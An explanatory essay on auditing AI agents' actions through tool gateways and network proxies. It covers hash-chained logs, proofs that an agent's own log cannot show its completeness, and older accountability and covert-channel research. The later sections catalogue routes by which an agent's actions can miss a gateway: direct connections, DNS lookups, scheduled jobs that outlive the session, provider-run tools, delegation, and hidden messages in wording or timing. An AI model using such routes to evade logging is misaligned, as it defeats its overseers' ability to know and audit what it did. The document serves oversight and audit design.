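# Complete records of AI agent actions: logging at tool gateways and network proxies

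## Agents, gateways and what a complete record means

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as looking things up, writing files, sending emails and moving money. The model produces only text. A program called the harness sends the model instructions, reads its replies, carries out the actions requested in them and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

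The harness usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Firms and auditors use that log to find out what an agent did, and Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs in high-risk systems. But if the harness leaves an action out, nothing in the log shows that it is missing. An obvious remedy is to record actions at a point the agent must pass through to reach the outside world, such as a server that forwards its requests or a proxy that carries its network traffic. The question is whether a record made there can show that no action is missing.

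### The path of a tool call

An online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The harness sends the model this message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. This one contains the function name `issue_refund`, the order number 1042 and the amount, 40 dollars. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model provider, whose servers produced the reply, can already keep a copy of the request, and so can whoever runs a proxy between the harness and the provider.

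Next the harness reads the reply and decides what to do with it. It normally writes its own entry at this point, but an entry can go missing without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. Dai and colleagues found that when the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and tells the model to try again with one. Neither the rejected reply nor the rejection appears in the saved file. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had rejections for this reason or one other. The rejected calls never took effect, so the gap doesn't affect an audit of finished actions, but it matters a good deal to an auditor who wants to know what the model tried to do.

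If the harness accepts the call, it passes it to a tool server, the program that carries it out. Many harnesses do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to discover and call tools. The client, which is the harness's side of the connection, sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. A gateway is a server that may sit between the client and the tool server. It forwards each request and may also check and record it. (Some agent software instead uses "gateway" for the channel through which users' messages reach the agent.) A tool gateway can read the whole request. MCP also lets a tool server mark simple arguments to be copied into the headers of the web request, so that machines along the way can act on them without reading the message body.

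The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in its guidance for server teams. The protocol no longer keeps a session that links one request to the next, so someone has to add an identifier to the requests to group a gateway's log entries by task. Engineers call the record of one task across several services a trace, and the entry for a single step a span.

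The tool server then calls the payment company, which moves the money. The tool server can record the payment in a log, and the payment company can record it in its ledger. The result returns through the gateway to the harness, which adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The Model Context Protocol lists security duties for servers and clients. The server's list covers input checks, access controls, rate limits and output cleaning. Only the client's list includes "Log tool usage for audit purposes", as a recommendation, so the protocol leaves the audit log to the harness by default.

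Other recorders work at a lower level and have no information about tools. The operating system can log every program that starts and every file that changes. An egress proxy, a server that relays a system's outgoing traffic, can log or refuse each connection. Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, so the proxy ordinarily keeps only flow records, which list addresses, ports, times and byte counts. With TLS interception, the proxy decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, so it can also record the content.

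Some tool calls never pass through the customer's gateway. When a developer turns on web search for Anthropic's models, Anthropic runs the searches on its own servers. One request from the harness may trigger several searches before an answer comes back, and the answer includes a report of the searches that ran.

### Three properties of a log

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since they were written. It satisfies occurrence if every entry corresponds to something that happened. It is complete if it has an entry for every action of a stated class in a stated period. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes occurrence and completeness from ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditors, who have long had to check accounts for both.

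The usual tool for integrity is the hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is an invented log of three refunds:

```
1 | 09:14 | refund | order 1042 | 40.00 | prev = 0
2 | 11:30 | refund | order 1077 | 15.00 | prev = H(line 1)
3 | 15:52 | refund | order 1101 | 62.50 | prev = H(line 2)
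```

If someone later changes the 15.00 in line 2 to 150.00, the fingerprint of line 2 changes, but line 3 still holds the old one, so the check fails. Deleting line 2 breaks the chain at the same place. Deleting line 3 is harder to notice because no later line points to it, and a person who controls the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint from the top. Storing the latest fingerprint with an outside party at regular intervals addresses both problems.

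Suppose instead that the agent made a fourth refund at 13:20 and the harness didn't log it. Line 3 still follows line 2 and stores the correct fingerprint, so every check passes. The file and any fingerprint stored outside it are byte for byte the same as on a day with only three refunds. No cryptography applied to these three lines can tell the two days apart. Zhao gives a formal proof of this point. An invented refund would pass the same checks, so the chain doesn't establish occurrence either.

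Dai and colleagues tested this on a real harness. They gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record, then made aider omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never produced in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28. This was expected from how a hash chain works, but it is useful to have it confirmed in working software.

Sealing is still useful, because many agents' logs lack even integrity. Pirch and colleagues report that most of the agents they examined keep a simple log file that the agent's own tools can overwrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a much stronger design, which combines a hash chain with fingerprints posted periodically to a public blockchain. In the paper's tests on synthetic workloads, the design caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show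 two readers different histories. It raised no false alarms and took about 48 microseconds per event. But the paper lists completeness as a "non-goal", because the guarantee covers only the events that reach the recorder.

Completeness also differs from integrity in that one cannot assess it from a file alone. The claim that a log is complete is meaningful only if it specifies the class of actions, the period and the boundary at which an action counts.

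The class of action alone can change whether a log counts as complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues count any discrete step as an action, including an approval, a request to another agent or a write to a file, while an accountant would count refunds. The same log may contain every refund and almost no file writes. The period matters too, because a refund that the agent requests at 23:59 and the payment company pays at 00:01 belongs to different days in different records. The boundary causes the most trouble in practice. If a request times out and the harness sends it again, the harness may correctly log one refund, the gateway two requests and the payment company one payment.

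Zhao asks for somewhat more to be specified before an auditor opens any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claims "our agent is safe" and "every action is logged" both fall short because they leave out most of these details.

The boundary also determines whether a gateway is a chokepoint, a component that every action of the stated class must pass through to take effect. If only the gateway holds the password to the payment company's system, it is a chokepoint for refunds made through that system. But if the agent's machine also has a copy of the password, a script can use it to issue a refund directly. That refund is an out-of-band action, meaning that it takes effect without passing through the gateway. A claim that the gateway's log is complete therefore also depends on where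 the passwords are stored, on the network rules and on the people who administer both. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system whose failure would break its security policy.

### One day of a refund agent

In an invented example, the shop's agent runs on the shop's own machines. A separate team runs the gateway in front of the refund tool, and an egress proxy keeps flow records of all outgoing connections without decrypting them. In one day the agent takes six actions. It makes three refunds through the gateway. It writes and runs a short script that sends a customer's address to a public lookup site. It has the model provider's servers run one web search. Finally, it hands a claim for a lost parcel to a courier firm's agent over a direct connection.

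If every recorder works as intended, the records hold the following.

| Action | Harness log | Gateway log | Network record | Model provider's log | Courier's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three refunds | Full entries | Full entries | Connections, no content | The model's requests and the results it received | Nothing |
| Request from the script | The command that started the script | Nothing | A connection, no content | The text of the script | Nothing |
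| Web search | A copy of the provider's report | Nothing | A connection to the provider, like any model call | Full entry | Nothing |
| Task for the courier's agent | The message and the answer | Nothing | A connection, no content | The model's request and the answer it received | The task and the steps its agent took |

The gateway's log is complete for refunds made through the gateway, but it contains only half of the day's six actions. A buyer who hears only that it is complete for refunds may well overestimate what it covers. The harness log, the network record and the provider's log each have something on all six actions. But the network record holds no content, and the provider's log, except for the search, shows only the model's requests and the harness's replies. Of these three, the harness log is the one that may be incomplete.

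An independent record is one written by a party or component that the agent and its harness do not control. Four of the five columns qualify, but none gives a full account of the day. The script's request is the least well recorded. Outside the harness, the only records of it are the script's text, which shows what the model proposed to send, and a flow record, which shows that something was sent. TLS interception at the proxy would capture the content. The provider's column also depends on whether the provider keeps its copies and will hand them over. Dai and colleagues obtained such copies from one provider for all 708 model calls in a set of runs.

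### Two answers in circulation

A sealed log can show that nobody has rewritten its entries, but inferring completeness from the seal assumes that the harness recorded every action. Sealed logs are still commonly treated as an adequate audit trail, and Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims typical of firms that operate agents. Relying on the seal is reasonable in the many disputes where nobody doubts that the action took place. When a coding agent deletes a production database, people want to know which command ran, which check let it through, whether a person approved it, and whether anyone has altered the entries since. A sealed log serves that purpose with little overhead and needs no extra server on the agent's path.

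The rival view is that a record can be called complete only if the agent cannot avoid it. Dai and colleagues argue that a harness must call the model and act on its environment, so an outside log at those two points will catch what the harness omits. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies the same principle in a test framework, which takes its evidence from channels that agents cannot manipulate and ignores their reports about themselves. This is easier to arrange in a test, where the evaluators supply every tool and mock service, than in a firm whose agent can reach the open internet.

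Using an independent record requires reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same activity in both directions and explaining every mismatch. Mismatches can be hard to explain. Zhao constructs a teaching case in which an agent's signed log verifies and shows three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by some route outside its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record proves that an email went out but not who sent it, and it does not cover messages that bypassed the mail gateway. Zhao therefore concludes that the evidence cannot establish that no action bypassed every recorded path.

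So the case for the gateway depends on whether every action of the relevant kind has to pass through it, and on how anyone would know. Proofs and calculations can establish what a log could show in principle, given assumptions about who is honest. Operating system designers have worked for decades on the reference monitor, a mechanism that is always invoked, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. Financial auditors have their own methods of testing whether the books leave anything out, though neither group had AI agents in mind. Product documentation lists what a gateway should record, and measurements show how much a proxy actually captures. In controlled experiments, researchers deliberately leave entries out of one record and count how many of the omissions a second record exposes. In field studies and the agent incidents of 2026, nobody has a full list of the omissions, so researchers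 can see which record caught an action that another missed, but they can't count the actions that every record missed.

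## What can be proved about a log written by one party or at a gateway

A log written by an agent cannot establish its own completeness. The proof takes a few lines once it is clear who can omit entries and who cannot. Zhao models this with two kinds of writer.

The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway or the server that issues permissions, is outside the audited party's control. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records.

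The claims under audit have the form "every action of this class in this period met this policy", and the auditor gives each claim one of three verdicts. CONTRADICTED means the records establish that an action of the class broke the policy. SUPPORTED means there is evidence that the records captured every action of the class and that each one met the policy. UNDECIDABLE covers all other cases, and the auditor names the missing record. The claim that an agent's log is complete also has this form, where the policy is "the action has an entry in the agent's log".

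### Same records, different histories

Zhao uses "world" for one possible history of the period, including the records it left behind. In world w, the auditor reads the records r(w). A decision rule can use only these records, so its verdict is a function of them, V(r(w)). The rule is sound if it returns SUPPORTED only in worlds where the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only in worlds where it is false.

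Suppose two worlds, w₁ and w₂, left the same records, so that r(w₁) = r(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. The rule must return the same verdict in both. SUPPORTED would be wrong in w₂, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in w₁, so a sound rule returns UNDECIDABLE. Zhao proves the other impossibility results by applying this argument, called the same-records lemma, to a suitable pair of worlds.

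For the coverage corollary, suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log and every entry conforms to the policy. If the claim is false, SUPPORTED is the wrong verdict. If it is true, imagine the same period with one extra action that broke the policy and that the audited party left out of the log. The log is unchanged but the claim is now false, so the lemma rules out SUPPORTED. More generally, the corollary applies whenever someone could add a violating action to any world without changing the independent records the auditor reads. An auditor who also has a gateway's log is therefore in the same position if the agent can bypass the gateway.

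The integrity corollary generalises the earlier example of the unlogged refund. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints (fingerprints of the log that another party keeps) are all calculated from the submitted entries, so they are the same whether or not an unlogged action took place. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the earlier framework that Zhao extends, grades how well a log resists modification and gives signed, hash-chained records the top grade, but these records are no better than a plain text file at revealing an action that was never logged.

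These results are close to obvious once stated, and they are useful mostly for ruling out remedies that cannot work. They also set a strict standard. UNDECIDABLE does not mean that the log is probably incomplete, and an operator with well-tested software may have good reason to believe that the software drops very little. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality and sampling, which financial auditors use when they accept less than certainty.

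### Why refuting a claim is easier

In Zhao's teaching case about emails, a firm's agent summarises files and sends documents. The firm's policy P-7 requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The claim is that every such email the agent sent in March met the policy. The auditor has the agent's log, the log of grants from the firm's authorization server, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

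On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The gateway's log and the agent's own log both record the delivery, but the authorization server has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete, these records prove that the agent sent an email without a grant. The claim that every email sent in March had a grant is then false, even if other records are missing and no matter how many other emails had grants. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every recorded delivery in March to a grant and have evidence that there were no others.

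But refutation also requires a complete record. Here the violation is the absence of a grant, and failing to find one proves it was absent only if the grant log is complete. For a different email, a storage migration had destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour. Nobody could find a grant, but there may have been one, so the verdict was UNDECIDABLE. To refute a claim of this kind, an auditor has to show that the grant log is complete, rather than the agent's log. This is usually easier because one server issues all the grants.

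### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

In the last part of the case, the gateway shows a fourth email that is missing from the agent's signed log. The authorization server has no grant for it.

A fourth possible explanation is that the log was rewritten. No outside party holds a checkpoint of it, so somebody could have removed an entry afterwards and rebuilt the chain. Assuming the log of grants is complete, each explanation has the following consequences.

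| Explanation | Is the agent's log incomplete? | Did the agent break P-7? | A record that could help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the email from a script or by some other unlogged route | Yes | Yes | The operating system's log of programs that ran |
| The harness sent the email but wrote no entry | Yes | Yes | The model provider's copy of the tool call |
| The harness wrote an entry, and someone later removed it | Yes | Yes | An outside checkpoint from before the removal |
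| A person used the agent's account | No | No, because the claim covers only the agent's emails | The gateway's record of which client connected |

The verdict depends on whether the agent sent the fourth email. If it did, the auditor doesn't need to know whether a script, a faulty harness or a deleted entry was involved, because in all three cases the agent sent an email without a grant and its log lacks that email. Engineers do need to know which it was to fix the problem. But the same three records could exist whether the agent or a colleague sent the email, so by the lemma it is UNDECIDABLE. Zhao's remedy is for the gateway to record the sending client as well as the account.

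If the gateway had also recorded three emails, the two logs would agree. That would be evidence of completeness only because the case stipulates that every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which neither log proves.

### When a gateway's log would be complete

Zhao's corollaries give necessary conditions only. They establish that support is impossible without certain evidence, but not that the evidence is enough. For a gateway one can state an argument for sufficiency with four premises, each about a named class of actions and a named period:

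1. Passage: every action of the class goes through the gateway before it takes effect.
2. Recording: the gateway writes an entry for each action that goes through it.
3. Retention: neither the agent nor the team that runs it can remove or change an entry.
4. Attribution: each entry identifies the agent that took the action.

Every action of the class that the agent took in the period went through the gateway, so the gateway wrote an entry for it, and that entry is still there and carries the agent's name. The log is therefore complete for that class. The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises.

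A single program does the recording, so engineers can test it directly. They can send a known number of requests through the gateway and count the log entries. They should also fill the gateway's disk or cut its connection to the log store, and check whether it keeps forwarding requests it can no longer record. If it does, a log that is normally complete may be missing requests made during a failure.

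Showing that a log has kept all its entries requires evidence about who has access to it, and a copy or checkpoint stored elsewhere. *CATP* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions on a local machine and keeps evidence of them. It also tests what checkpoints add, using a log of 600 entries with checkpoints after entries 200 and 400. The testers cut the log to 550 entries and, separately, to 350. Both shortened logs passed the local check, because a hash chain with its end removed is still valid. An auditor holding the checkpoint at 400 could detect the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550. More frequent checkpoints reduce the number of entries that can be removed undetected, provided that someone publishes the checkpoints, keeps them out of the operator's reach and compares them with the log. The released *CATP* software prepares checkpoints but has no component that publishes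 them at intervals.

If an attacker takes over the machine on which the log is written, Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee only the history from before the takeover, because the attacker can afterwards write false entries with valid fingerprints. Retention is therefore easier to defend if the gateway runs on a machine that the agent can reach only by sending it requests.

An auditor can attribute actions to the agent only if the agent has credentials that nobody else uses. Without them, the gateway's log may still contain every action the agent took, but mixed with other people's, as with the fourth email. The auditor would know that the log includes all of the agent's actions but could not tell which ones they were.

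Passage is the hardest of the four to establish. Recording, retention and attribution concern the gateway and its log, which someone can inspect, whereas passage depends on every copy of every password, every network connection that the agent's machine can open, and every other system that can produce the same effect. The gateway's log can't establish passage, because it would be the same on a day when the agent makes one refund without going through the gateway as on an otherwise identical day when it doesn't. The same-records lemma therefore applies to it as it did to the harness log.

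The evidence for passage has to come from configuration and from attempts to bypass the gateway. Zhao treats a configuration as weak evidence about March because it can show what an agent could do but not what it did. Passage depends on what the agent could do, so network rules and the locations of passwords become the main evidence. They have to cover the whole period, because a password copied to the agent's machine for a single afternoon is enough to make passage false. Testers can also try to produce the effect without using the gateway. One success refutes passage, but failures rule out only the routes they tried.

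A record kept where the effect occurs can reduce reliance on configuration. A payment company's ledger, for example, contains every refund it paid, including any that a script requested directly with a copied password. If the ledger and the gateway's log match for the whole period, no refund through that company bypassed the gateway. This comparison covers only one company and one kind of effect.

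### Honest gateways and invented actions

Zhao's model assumes that independent writers are accurate. In the email case, the IT department exports the gateway's log and the identity team exports the log of grants. Both teams are separate from the one that runs the agent, but all three work for the firm making the claim. That separation may be enough for the firm's internal auditor. A customer or regulator who doubts the firm as a whole should count all three teams as the audited party. That leaves no independent record, so the coverage corollary applies in full.

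Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes this objection to gateways in general. In several products and draft standards that the paper surveys, a gateway or proxy controlled by the agent's operator signs a receipt for each action. Figuera proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the service receiving the request instead signs the receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public log. The owner looks up the receipts by the authorization token that the agent presented. The design assumes an adversary who controls the agent, the machine it runs on, the network path and all the operator's monitoring.

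For the refund agent, this would move the record from the shop's gateway to the payment company, which the agent can't avoid if that company is to move money. But the protections require at least one of the services to be honest, and the owner can't count on the others to issue receipts. The owner's search would also miss a request made under a different token. Services have to choose to take part, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to. The paper treats whether the set of receipts is complete as a separate question from whether each receipt is valid. A missing receipt may mean that nothing happened or that the service did not issue one.

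The model also assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take, but real software can do so. The fabricated replies that Dai and colleagues inserted into a coding agent's record passed every check of the hash chain. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, because dropping it only adds possible worlds, and the pairs of worlds used in the proofs are still among them. Refutation, however, becomes harder. In the case of the email to the press address, the gateway showed a delivery from the account, and only the agent's own entry tied the delivery to the agent. If such entries may be invented, the auditor needs the gateway to identify the client. An operator has little to gain from inventing a violation, but a faulty harness could still record one that never happened.

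### Logs that other parties check

An older line of research does not rely on a trusted gateway. Each machine keeps its own log, and the machines it communicates with hold enough evidence to detect a false log. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes such a system for networks whose machines belong to different organisations.

Before machine A sends a message to machine B, it logs the message and attaches a signed fingerprint of its log up to that entry. B checks the signature, logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signed fingerprint of its own log. Each machine then has proof that the other has logged the exchange. Every machine also has witnesses, which are other machines that check its log. They collect its fingerprints, request the log and check that it contains an entry matching each fingerprint. They then run a reference copy of the machine's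 software on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged outputs.

PeerReview distinguishes two findings. A machine is "exposed" if another machine has proof that it misbehaved, and "suspected" if it has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a request. The guarantee has four parts:

- A machine that never acknowledges a message from a correct machine is eventually suspected by every correct machine, permanently.
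- If a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, directly or through a chain of messages, then every correct machine eventually exposes or permanently suspects the culprit or a faulty accomplice that passed on the effects.
- No correct machine permanently suspects another correct machine.
- No correct machine ever exposes another correct machine.

The paper uses "completeness" for the first two parts, where it refers to catching faults. The log itself is guaranteed only to contain an entry for each message exchanged with a correct machine. Two faulty machines can exchange a message and both omit it from their logs. Haeberlen and colleagues give an example in which each machine lends out ten units of storage. Machine C requests more from B without returning what it already has, and B, which is also faulty, does not report this. Machine A cannot expose C because it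 has received only correct messages from B.

The guarantee does not cover some other faults. A fault that never affects a message, such as an overheating processor, leaves nothing to detect. A weather station can report a false wind speed, and replaying its software will reproduce the false report. A missing message may only be late, so silence is grounds for suspicion but not proof. The guarantee also assumes that the software is deterministic, that signatures cannot be forged, that the network eventually delivers messages, and that for every machine, either it or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

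Guaranteeing that last assumption takes many witnesses. In a network of 1,000 machines of which up to a tenth may be faulty, each machine needs 100 witnesses to ensure that at least one is correct. By the formula in the paper, nine are enough if we accept a one-in-a-million chance that some machine has only faulty witnesses.

Haeberlen and colleagues introduce PeerReview through a simpler design, FullReview, in which a trusted party relays every message to everyone. They say this design clearly catches every fault and accuses nobody falsely, but they call its central assumption unrealistic. Such a trusted relay is very close to a gateway that satisfies passage, recording and retention. The assumption is more realistic inside one firm that owns its network than across the Internet, the setting they considered.

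*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to software that its users cannot modify or inspect. Alice relies on a program that Bob runs on his computer inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. The virtual machine's monitor logs all messages and every other input that could affect the run, including the exact moment of each interruption. Alice replays the log on her own reference copy. Bob's machine counts as correct if the reference copy, given the same starting state and network inputs, can produce the same network output. A full audit of a faulty machine always reports a fault and yields evidence that a third party can verify, and no audit reports a fault on a correct machine. Alice doesn't have to trust Bob's monitor. If she checks only parts of the log, she can miss faults in the rest.

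The definition of a fault determines what the audit can miss. A bug in the reference software or a false local input recurs in the replay, so the audit passes it. Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on 26 programs for cheating in the online game Counterstrike. It could detect all of them, but only four would be detectable however someone built them. To avoid detection, a player could, for example, run an aiming program outside the virtual machine and feed its movements in through the USB port.

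An agent's harness would suit this scheme even though the model's replies vary from run to run. The replies reach the harness over the network, so the monitor would log them as inputs and the replay would test only the harness. The scheme is again weak at the other end of the connection, because Alice can check the log only against signed fingerprints that she or someone else has received. If the model provider and an outside website keep none, Bob can omit an entire exchange with both, inputs and outputs together, and the shortened log will replay without error as long as no later message depends on what he left out. Haeberlen and colleagues left dealings with parties outside the scheme to future work. For secret communication with other machines, they propose a monitor on Bob's computer that Alice can trust and that would control the channel between the program and the outside.

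## Routes by which an action can miss the gateway

To check that every action of a class goes through the gateway, an operator has to work out how else the agent could produce the same effect. An agent that can run code and reach the internet usually has several other routes, which the table sorts into nine types. The last column gives the exclusion an operator should add to a completeness claim if no other record covers the route.

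| Route | Why the gateway has no entry | Another record that may have one | What to exclude if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network connection | The agent's machine contacts the service itself | Flow records; the service's own log | Every service the machine can reach directly |
| Permitted service that relays traffic | The agent contacts an allowed service, which contacts another | The relaying service's log | Whatever the allowed service does next |
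| Name lookup | The request goes to a name server, not to a tool | The name server's query log | Information sent in lookups |
| Change to a local file or process | The operating system makes the change on the agent's machine | The operating system's audit log | Changes to that machine |
| Local tool server | The harness and the tool exchange text within one machine | The tool's log; the operating system's log of programs | Tools on that machine |
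| Code or scheduled job that outlives the session | It runs later, without the harness | The scheduler's log; the operating system's audit log | Effects of code the agent left behind |
| Tool on the model provider's servers | The provider runs it | The provider's log; its report in the response | Tools the provider runs |
| Task given to another agent or a person | The delegate uses its own accounts and connections | The delegate's records | Everything after the handover |
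| Message that leads a human to act | The human acts under their own name | The log of the system the human used | Actions people take on the agent's advice |

These exclusions can leave a claim with very little content. If the agent's machine can reach the payment company directly and nobody else keeps a record of refunds, the operator can claim only that the log contains every refund sent through the gateway, which amounts to saying that the gateway's recorder works.

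### The agent's machine and its network

Pirch and colleagues report that agents increasingly connect to tools directly. Security researchers used to assume that agents acted almost entirely through MCP, in which case a gateway would cover most actions. Even an MCP call may bypass the gateway, because some calls don't use the network. OpenAI's developer guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes servers that exchange text with the harness through standard input and output, which connects two programs on the same machine. A gateway that only receives network requests doesn't record these calls.

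The operating system can record these local actions, but its record may also have gaps. Pirch and colleagues monitored agents from the operating system's kernel during tests. They warn that a monitor attached to one process can miss other processes that the first one starts. It can also miss tools in containers (isolated environments for running software), because a separate background program starts the containers. They extended their monitor to cover both cases and report that it then worked for every combination they tested.

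Scheduled jobs make it harder to define the period a claim covers. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, a timer can start work without a message from a user. If the harness runs the job, its usual log may cover it, but a job the agent left with the operating system's scheduler can run after the harness has stopped. An agent might create a job on Monday that sends a file on Friday, so anyone making a claim about Monday's actions has to specify which date counts.

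Network rules can remove many of the direct routes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent can connect only to name servers, the gateway and one model provider, so it cannot reach the Kubernetes control server directly. The tool servers behind the gateway hold the passwords. If an agent gets past the gateway with a stolen password, the control server still records its requests in a separate audit log and checks them against its own rules. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not show how well the design works.

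An agent can still send information out through permitted connections. Before a program connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address on a name server. If the name server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query to the server responsible for that name, whose owner may learn the requested name. Narasimha's example rules permit lookups of any name. They also permit the connection to the model provider, which Narasimha lists as a remaining risk because the agent sends the provider whatever is in its context. Relays cause a similar problem. If the rules allow a translation site that fetches web pages on request, a flow record shows the connection to that site but not which page it fetched.

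### Tools that the model provider runs

According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, web search, web page retrieval and code execution run on Anthropic's servers, while shell commands and text editing run in the customer's application. *Server tools*, also from Anthropic, states that "you don't handle execution" for the tools on its servers. The harness can log what the provider reported about those tools, but it has no record of its own to check the report against.

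Some MCP calls also miss the gateway because the model provider makes them. OpenAI lets a developer name a remote MCP server in a request, and OpenAI's servers then call it directly. The response lists the arguments and the output, but the call doesn't pass through a gateway on the customer's network, even one built for MCP. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with the server, so the harness can log each call in advance, but the developer can turn approval off. An operator could probably route these calls through the gateway by giving OpenAI the gateway's address instead of the tool server's. This wouldn't work for built-in web search, which has no such address to replace.

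The provider's report can also leave out searches. In newer versions of Anthropic's web search, the model by default writes code that runs the searches and filters the results. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documents a setting, `response_inclusion`, that a developer can change from "full" to "excluded" to save on output. The response then omits that code's search calls and their results, but still shows in full any searches the model calls directly. A developer trying to cut costs could therefore remove the customer's only copy of some searches, and the only remaining record would be the provider's internal log, if it keeps one.

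A proxy on the connection to the model provider would not capture the actions of tools that the provider runs itself. Opper's *Provider server-side tools* describes a commercial gateway that forwards the request unchanged, after which the provider runs the tool and returns the result in the same response. The gateway can copy that response, but the tool's own actions, such as a web search, don't pass through it.

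### Other agents and people

If the refund agent hands a lost-parcel claim to the courier's agent through the shop's gateway, the gateway would record only one task and one answer. The courier's agent might take twenty steps to produce that answer, but those steps would appear only in the courier's records. Similarly, if the refund agent uses the gateway to ask a warehouse worker to send a replacement lamp, the gateway would record the request and the reply, but not the worker's steps.

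A message from the agent can lead someone to act even when it assigns no task. Suppose the agent tells an employee that order 1042 qualifies for a refund, and the employee issues it on the payment company's website. The company's ledger shows the refund under the employee's name, and the gateway has no entry for it. An accountant would reasonably call this the employee's action, while someone investigating the agent's influence would want to count it. The operator has to decide whether such refunds count as agent actions before comparing the records. Otherwise, the same refund could be used to argue either that the gateway missed an agent action or that it didn't.

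### The confinement problem

Several of these routes can carry information out of the shop without changing an order or an account. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how to stop a program from doing this. A customer runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The customer has evidence of a wrong answer in the answer itself, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

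The service might write the data to a file that the service's owner can read. It might encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the signal from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson calls the file a storage channel, the bill a legitimate channel and the changes in speed a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

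Total isolation would prevent a confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system. This would solve the problem, but Lampson considers it impractical. He proposes a weaker rule, transitivity, which requires that any program a confined program calls also be confined if the customer doesn't trust it. The refund agent breaks this rule when it contacts the courier's agent, unless the shop trusts the courier's agent not to pass the data on.

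Lampson proposes that the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down or add unnecessary disk reads to hide its real workload. This may take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

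An agent's ordinary actions can also carry hidden messages, as Lampson's bill can. The agent has to choose some wording for an email and some time for a refund, and either choice could convey a message to someone who knows what to look for. Even if the gateway logs the email or refund in full, people reading the log may not recognise the message.

### Limiting a channel without closing it

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* is a chapter of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for evaluating secure computers. It uses "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, for any channel a program can use to transfer information against the system's security policy. It classifies capacities above 100 bits per second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and those below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible,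 systems be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives three ways to handle a known covert channel: eliminate it, reduce its capacity, or audit its use. Eliminating a channel often means programs can no longer share a resource. A designer can give each security level its own block of memory, but some blocks may then sit idle while others run short. Some hardware, such as the connections between a computer's components, can't be divided among users.

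Reducing a channel's capacity can slow the system much less. Many operating systems numbered new processes consecutively, so a program could tell from gaps in the numbers whether another program had started a process. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make that capacity negligible with almost no loss of performance. But this works only for channels that someone has identified, and Millen (1987) notes that the methods for finding them were imperfect. Even the error message a program receives when it is denied access to a file can convey information.

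A low-capacity channel can still leak something important. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so a channel at the Orange Book's audit threshold could carry it in about nine minutes. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) argues that a slow channel only delays a leak. In one of its examples, a channel sends a bit about every 17 minutes and is wrong a quarter of the time. A spy can send the answer to a yes-or-no question with 99 percent reliability by repeating it for about five hours.

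Proctor and Neumann also argue that covert channels can be avoided, and propose systems in which each processor handles data at only one security level. This could remove channels between programs inside a firm, but an agent that uses an outside company's model still has to send text to that company. Limiting the capacity of that connection doesn't help much either, because the agent needs to send far more than a few bits.

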